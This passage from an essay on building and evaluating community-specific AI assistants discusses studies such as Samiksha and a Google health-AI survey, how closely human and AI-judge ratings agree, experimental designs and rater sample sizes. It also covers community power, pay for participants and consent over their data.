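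Few small builders can apply the principle to every part of their assistant, because most rely on another company's base model. A Black founder is also only one of millions of Black users. Even in the comparison of ChatBlackGPT with ChatGPT, the researchers were the only community raters.

### Choosing the goals

Asking people early can reveal goals a builder would not have guessed. Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington (2026), in *Promise or Peril?*, surveyed 18 Black adults in the south-eastern United States about AI in health care, then held workshops with 16 of them. Several participants hoped AI could help protect Black patients from biased doctors, an idea the researchers call AI as "armor". They imagined AI giving a second opinion, or checking afterwards that a patient had received the right treatment.

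Fourteen of the 18 participants expected that more AI in medicine would reduce unfair treatment by race. But one pointed out that even if software detected a patient's pain, the patient would still depend on staff for medicine. Seven participants wanted to use a mental health chatbot and eight did not. Some thought a chatbot could help between therapy sessions, while others feared that people would stop seeing a doctor.

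Parker and colleagues develop that fear into a warning about "harmful reliance". It occurs when a tool harms people's well-being and works less well than ordinary care, yet people with poor access to care use it most. Heavy use by the community would then be a bad sign, although most companies would count it as success. The researchers also suggest that if some harms are inevitable, developers should ask whether to build the tool at all. Community members can't weigh in on that question if builders ask them only which features they want.

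All three researchers work at Google, which recruited the participants from its own pool of volunteers. Participants also had to be interested in racial equity in health. The study is therefore a good source of possible goals, but it doesn't reliably show how many Black Americans share them.

Community members can also write the rules for how an assistant behaves. *Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, describes STELA, an American project in which focus groups of people from underrepresented communities discussed and defined how a chatbot should behave.

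### Writing the questions

Samiksha itself is an Indian project in which community members write the test. Microsoft Research India runs it with Karya, a company that pays people across India for data work, and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, describe a pilot on health, which had four steps:

1. Researchers interviewed five civil society organisations, four of which already ran chatbots.
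2. They grouped what they heard into eight main topics, such as maternal health and care for older people, and four criteria for a good answer.
3. Karya recruited 15 native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, who wrote 810 questions they might ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist.
4. Three models answered the questions, and 23 native speakers rated the answers. Twelve of the raters had also written questions.

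The questions were often about family as much as medicine. One woman had given birth by caesarean six years earlier, and everyone was now telling her to have another child. She asked whether she could have a vaginal birth this time. Another writer asked whom to believe when the older women at home recommend breastfeeding right after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it. A translated medical exam would probably not include either question.

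The writers followed the researchers' examples too closely. After seeing a question about snake bites, several wrote about rat bites. Many questions from real chatbot logs made little sense outside the conversation they came from, so a builder who uses logs should keep the earlier messages too.

The larger project followed the same procedure with 14 organisations. Its writers produced 23,785 questions in 11 languages on health, law, finance and education, and people rated answers from 14 models.

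Community influence had limits in both rounds. The organisations in the pilot told researchers that people rarely give all the relevant details at first, so a chatbot should ask for more before advising. But the test included only one answer to each question, and none of the four criteria specifically rewarded a useful follow-up question. The same problem arose in the larger project when someone asked in Kannada what the health centre in their village offered. The model had no information about which village this was and gave a general answer, which raters marked down. Bhat and colleagues agree that asking would have been better and plan to test such cases separately.

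The organisations also disagreed with one another. One favoured a reassuring answer, even if slightly misleading, provided it also referred the user to a nearby clinic. Another wanted complete, accurate answers with references. The researchers condensed their advice into one set of criteria, which makes a test easier to run but hides this disagreement about values. It would be better to keep both positions and see which users prefer which kind of answer.

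### Judging the answers

An answer can be accurate and still fail the person who asked. CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives a hypothetical example of a woman who writes in a mix of Hindi and English that her husband sometimes hits her. She wants to be safe but does not want him jailed. The chatbot replies in English, citing the domestic violence law and telling her to go to a protection officer or a magistrate. CIP prefers a reply in the same mix of languages that offers a confidential 24-hour helpline, or one that explains that a court can order her husband not to harm her without jailing him.

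Those replies are more useful, but the explanation of the court order doesn't mention that a husband who breaks such an order can go to jail under Indian law. The woman would want to know that before applying. A neighbour might judge the tone of the reply better than a lawyer would, but the lawyer is more likely to notice the omission.

In Samiksha's pilot, raters without medical training also found it hard to judge whether answers were correct. Raters in the larger project instead said whether they would trust an answer completely, check it first or want an expert's opinion. Trust is worth measuring, but people may also trust a wrong answer if it sounds confident.

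The rating format also affected how models ranked. GPT-5 came last of the 14 models when people scored answers one at a time, but second when they chose the better of two. One possible reason is that each problem a rater ticked, such as excessive length or awkward wording, lowered an answer's single score. A long, thorough answer could lose points for these faults and still beat a less thorough one. The single scores were also close together: only 0.25 points separated the best and worst models on a scale from 1 to 3. In the paired test, raters called both answers bad 23.8% of the time, which a ranking of models would not show.

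Raters need to come from the users' region as well as speak their language. Some answers to Indian users' questions in Bengali recommended payment apps from Bangladesh or cited its labour law. The models had not received the users' location, so the mistake was understandable, but a rater in Dhaka might not have noticed it. Bhat and colleagues also cite research in which people outside a region were more likely than residents to accept exaggerated depictions of it as typical.

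### Where people and AI judges disagreed

In the pilot, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M also judged the answers. Their scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with people's scores. When choosing between answers, people preferred those from Alibaba's Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o preferred those from Sarvam-M.

A low correlation between AI judges' ratings and people's could mean that people disagree among themselves. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) checked this in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* with an older set of everyday questions in eight Indian languages, where three people had rated each answer. The table shows average correlations between pairs of raters, using five AI judges.

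| Criterion | Two people | Two AI judges | One person and one AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Invented facts | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Doing the task as asked | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

When rating answers for language and invented facts, the AI judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less. They agreed with people more on whether an answer did the task, which is easier to check. Agreement among AI judges is therefore weak evidence that a community would agree with them.

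Averaging the AI judges' scores helps only up to a point. The published figures imply that, for language, the average of an unlimited number of these judges would correlate at about 0.40 with the average of two people's scores, whereas a third person's scores correlated at about 0.43. A large panel of AI judges could therefore almost replace one human rater, but not a group of them.

For the Samiksha health answers, the correlation between AI judges' scores and people's scores averaged only 0.09. The released data does not identify which rater gave which score, so nobody can work out how much of the low correlation comes from disagreement among the people. A builder should give each rater an anonymous code and keep it with the ratings.

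AI judges have looked better in other studies. In the farming project in Kenya and Bihar, Collis and colleagues found that an AI judge and human agronomists gave broadly similar scores. But the agronomists rated every model highly, with no significant differences, which left little room for disagreement. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) summarises an Indian comparison in which people and an AI judge ranked models similarly overall (0.76, where 1 means identical rankings). On individual pairs of answers, their agreement was only 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. AI judges can help a builder cut twenty versions of an assistant to three, but people should make the final choice.

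### Crossing the base model and the community layer

If a specialised assistant beats ChatGPT, the reason could be its base model, its fine-tuning, its system prompt or the documents it retrieves. A builder can separate these causes by testing a general-purpose model and the same model fine-tuned on the community's data, each with and without the community layer, meaning the system prompt and retrieval. All four assistants answer the same questions. The figures in this invented example are the share of answers that members found useful.

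| Base model | Community layer off | Community layer on |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 60% | 72% |
| Fine-tuned | 66% | 73% |

The finished product beats the plain model by 13 points, and a builder who tested only those two might credit the fine-tuning. But the layer alone raises the general model's score by 12 points. Fine-tuning adds 6 points without the layer and only 1 with it. This builder could probably skip the training and its upkeep. The difference between the layer's two effects is called the interaction:

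$$(73 - 66) - (72 - 60) = -5$$

A negative interaction means fine-tuning and the layer partly do the same job, whereas a positive one would mean each works better with the other.

The versions without the layer should still have a plain system prompt and ordinary web search. Otherwise the test would measure the value of search in general rather than the value of the community's own sources. If the layer helps, the builder can then test the prompt and the retrieval separately. Outsiders cannot run this experiment on Latimer or Aisha, because only the companies can switch the layers off, but they can still compare the finished products. The builder should also include a current version of ChatGPT or Claude, which most users would otherwise choose.

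### Running the comparison

Raters should see two answers to the same question side by side, unlabelled and in random order, and be able to say that both are good or both are bad. Some answers will still be recognisable, for example because they cite a Black newspaper. The builder can ask raters to guess which assistant wrote each answer, then check whether the result holds among those who guessed wrong.

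Accuracy, usefulness and fit with the community's values need separate ratings, and partly different raters. Experts should check accuracy against references. People who might ask a question in real life should say which answer they would act on.

Values fit is harder to test, because neither a preference between two answers nor a survey score shows how well an assistant's advice matches the spread of views in a community. For the care-home question, members could write what they would advise and why before seeing any answers. The builder could then count how often each assistant's replies include each position, and ask members whether a reply treats their position fairly. The builder should break down the results by age, region and other relevant differences, because a reply that most members like may still ignore the views of the rest.

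### How many raters?

Suppose 58% of 200 ratings favour the specialised assistant. If each rating comes from a different person, the 95% confidence interval is

$$0.58 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{200}} = 0.58 \pm 0.068$$

or about 51% to 65%. If the builder repeated the study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true share. This one lies just above 50%, so the preference is probably real.

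Now suppose that only ten people took part and each gave 20 ratings. One person may like long answers and choose them again and again, so the 20 ratings are not independent. Statisticians measure this with the within-rater correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if a person's choices are no more alike than different people's and 1 if they are always the same. With *m* ratings per person, the variance of the result grows by a factor called the design effect:

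$$1 + (m - 1)\rho = 1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$$

With a correlation of just 0.1, the 200 ratings carry as much information as 200/2.9, or about 69, independent ones. The interval widens to about 46% to 70%, so people might prefer the general assistant. A standard correction for the small number of raters would widen it slightly more, to about 45% to 71%.

Collecting more ratings from the same ten people would not solve the problem. Their ratings could count as at most 10/0.1, or 100, independent ones, so the interval would be no narrower than 48% to 68%. Recruiting 100 people to give two ratings each would bring it back to about 51% to 65% without increasing the total number of ratings.

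To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 58%, the builder needs about 300 independent ratings. At the same correlation between one person's ratings, that means about 880 ratings if each person gives 20 (44 people), or about 335 if each gives two (167 people). The Samiksha pilot paid 20 rupees per rating task, so 880 ratings would cost 17,600 rupees, before recruitment and training. The builder needs this many ratings for each comparison, and should name the most important comparison in advance, because testing several pairs on three measures will probably produce some differences by chance.

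These calculations assume that each rating concerns a different question. If many people rate the same few questions, their ratings will be related for that reason too, and the result may not apply to other questions.

### Consultation without power

Critics can object that a community may spend months advising on an assistant and still have no power over it. Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* argues that discussions about developing and governing language models take place largely in the Global North and in settings led by states or companies. Samiksha moved some of the work elsewhere, and CIP argues that a few distant institutions should not decide what good performance means. But the researchers still chose the models, turned the interviews into topics and criteria, and analysed the results, and no participant could make a developer change a model.

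A builder has more control over its own assistant than testers have over GPT-5, so it can give members more power. Without some such power, members can't make the builder respond to their concerns. The builder could let a panel of members add test questions, see all the results and publish objections. It could also let the panel delay a release if the assistant fails a test that both sides agreed on beforehand.

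Panels can misuse power too. A panel of respected elders might want the assistant to tell a young woman that her attraction to women is an illness. The panel should therefore have to meet any minimum standards the builder has adopted, such as factual accuracy, and it should include people whom the community's leaders would not have picked.

### Unpaid work

The Samiksha researchers did not pay the civil society organisations in the pilot, though they wrote that they would do so as the work expanded. They did not pay the 14 organisations in the larger project for their time either. The interviews with these organisations supplied the topics and criteria on which the rest of the work depended, so the organisations should arguably have been paid.

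Karya paid its workers 10 rupees for each question they wrote or adapted and 20 for each set of ratings in the pilot. The workers had to record a spoken explanation for every rating, which they found difficult and slow. The larger project kept this requirement for only one of the four measures. People who think carefully earn less per hour when they are paid per task, so an hourly rate would suit this work better.

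### Who volunteers

The people who take part are often younger and more comfortable with technology than the community as a whole. The 15 question writers in the Samiksha pilot were between 19 and 36, and only one had no education beyond high school. Care for older people was one of their topics, but no older person wrote about it. In the Google workshops, 14 of the 18 people enrolled were aged 18 to 24 or 35 to 44, and all but one had used AI before.

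Paying a recruitment company does not remove this problem. Re³Culture used one and still screened for people familiar with language models. A builder can set quotas for age, education and region, and interview people by telephone or in person. It should also look for people who tried the assistant and gave up. One organisation in the pilot said its own chatbot had failed to catch on because health workers preferred to ask colleagues or search Google, which a panel of enthusiastic users would probably not have revealed.

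### Who controls the data?

People may be willing to give a builder their questions, voice recordings, ratings and chats for one purpose but not another. In *An Investigation into Black and Brown Communities’ Engagement with Data & Technology*, Al-Haque, Thompson and colleagues surveyed 60 technology users, most of them Black. With consent, 36 were comfortable with or indifferent to researchers using their data, but 31 were uncomfortable with for-profit companies doing so. Without consent, 46 were uncomfortable with their data being used, and 51 were uncomfortable with a company using it.

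The survey recruited people through a local organisation that works on data rights, and no respondent was over 44, so the proportions may not hold more widely. It also asked about companies in general, not about a company whose founder belongs to the community. Still, a builder like Latimer's should not assume that a shared identity is enough. Respondents wanted to know how an organisation would collect and analyse their data and what came of it, and many disliked giving consent once and then hearing nothing more. One suggested a "warning label" summarising the risks.

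A builder should ask separately for permission to use data for testing, for training and for sale to others, and report back on what it did with the data. Before collecting anything, it should also explain how far people can withdraw their data later. If a family withdraws a recorded story, the builder can delete it from a retrieval database, and the assistant will no longer find it there. Removing the story's influence from a model already trained on it is much harder and may require retraining the model.
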